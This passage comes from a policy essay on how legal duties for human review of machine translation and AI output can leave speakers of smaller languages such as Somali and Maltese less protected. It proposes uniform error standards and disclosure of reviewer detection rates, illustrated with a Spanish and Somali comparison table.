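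How serious this risk is depends on whether the law also requires the organisation to serve people in that language. A US hospital must take reasonable steps to give each patient with limited English meaningful access to care, so it can't ignore its Somali-speaking patients. If it stopped using machine translation, it would no longer have a duty to review the output, but it would have to rely on interpreters or human translators instead. The AI Act's oversight articles don't require a company to offer its system in Latvian, so the company could leave the language out to avoid paying for Latvian-speaking overseers. Social media platforms can't easily stop people from posting in Maltese, so they are more likely to neglect Maltese-speaking users than to withdraw the service from them.

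No study appears to have examined whether any of these rules has led a company to stop supporting a language. It is too early to tell whether the AI Act's oversight duties have this effect.

The American Hospital Association objected to a proposed requirement to provide translation services in 15 languages and suggested focusing on languages that are spoken locally. A local focus makes sense if it moves effort to the languages patients use, but the same reasoning can remove protection from the smallest groups. KFF Health News' *Non-English Speakers Face Health Setback If Trump Loosens Language Rules* describes an earlier proposal that questioned the need for written notices about translation services. The government argued in part that some notices were in languages that only a few dozen people in the area spoke, but for those people the notice might be the only sign that they could ask for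 help.

A duty that depends on the supply of reviewers is harder to defend. The AI Act links oversight to risk, which should mean more review in languages where the system makes more mistakes. Those languages often have fewer reviewers, so a duty based on supply would often require less review in them. It would also give companies a reason not to hire reviewers. In 2024, X had only 15 moderators whose primary language was Spanish, so a duty based on its existing staff would have required very little review in Spanish.

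The AI Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The EU has since relaxed this duty, partly because of the cost to smaller companies, and they now only have to take measures to support that understanding. If lawmakers treated reviewers' language skills the same way, a hospital might comply by advertising for a Somali-speaking reviewer, even if it found nobody.

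A better compromise would let organisations use different methods to meet the same standard in every language. Where mistakes are dangerous, the law could set one maximum residual error rate for all languages. A hospital without enough Somali reviewers could then commission a translation from scratch or have an interpreter explain the instructions by phone. Any exemption for a shortage of reviewers should be temporary and require the organisation to publish the pay it offered them, since low pay causes some shortages.

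### Disclosures that would reveal unequal protection

None of the three rules requires organisations to publish how long reviewers spend on each language or how many errors they catch. In the Seattle example, the hospital could truthfully say that a qualified translator had reviewed every section in both languages. The table shows what readers could learn from a few more figures. Its last column describes a careless reviewer of the Somali text who notices only 10% of errors.

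| Disclosure | Spanish | Somali | Somali, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Review time per section | 1.2 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| Sections corrected | 6% | 74% | 9% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Sections still faulty | 1.4% | 18.4% | 82.8% |

The careless Somali review looks almost the same as the Spanish one unless organisations report the detection rate. Anyone can also use that rate to estimate how many errors the text originally contained, if reviewers changed only faulty sections. Organisations should also say how they measured detection, including how many errors they planted and of what kind.

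An organisation that reports coverage should also report how many texts it withheld in each language, because it could reach 100% coverage by releasing almost nothing. It should report review time alongside the time patients wait, because a 14-minute review may come at the end of a three-day queue.

In their Digital Services Act audit, Trujillo and colleagues recommend checking reports automatically before publication, which would catch missing languages and misplaced country codes. They also recommend clearer definitions, so that companies calculate the same figure in the same way.

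Publishing detection rates for the smallest languages can reveal an individual reviewer's performance, since a company may have only one reviewer for a language such as Maltese. The company could give the exact figure only to the regulator and publish an average over several years, which would also be based on a larger sample.
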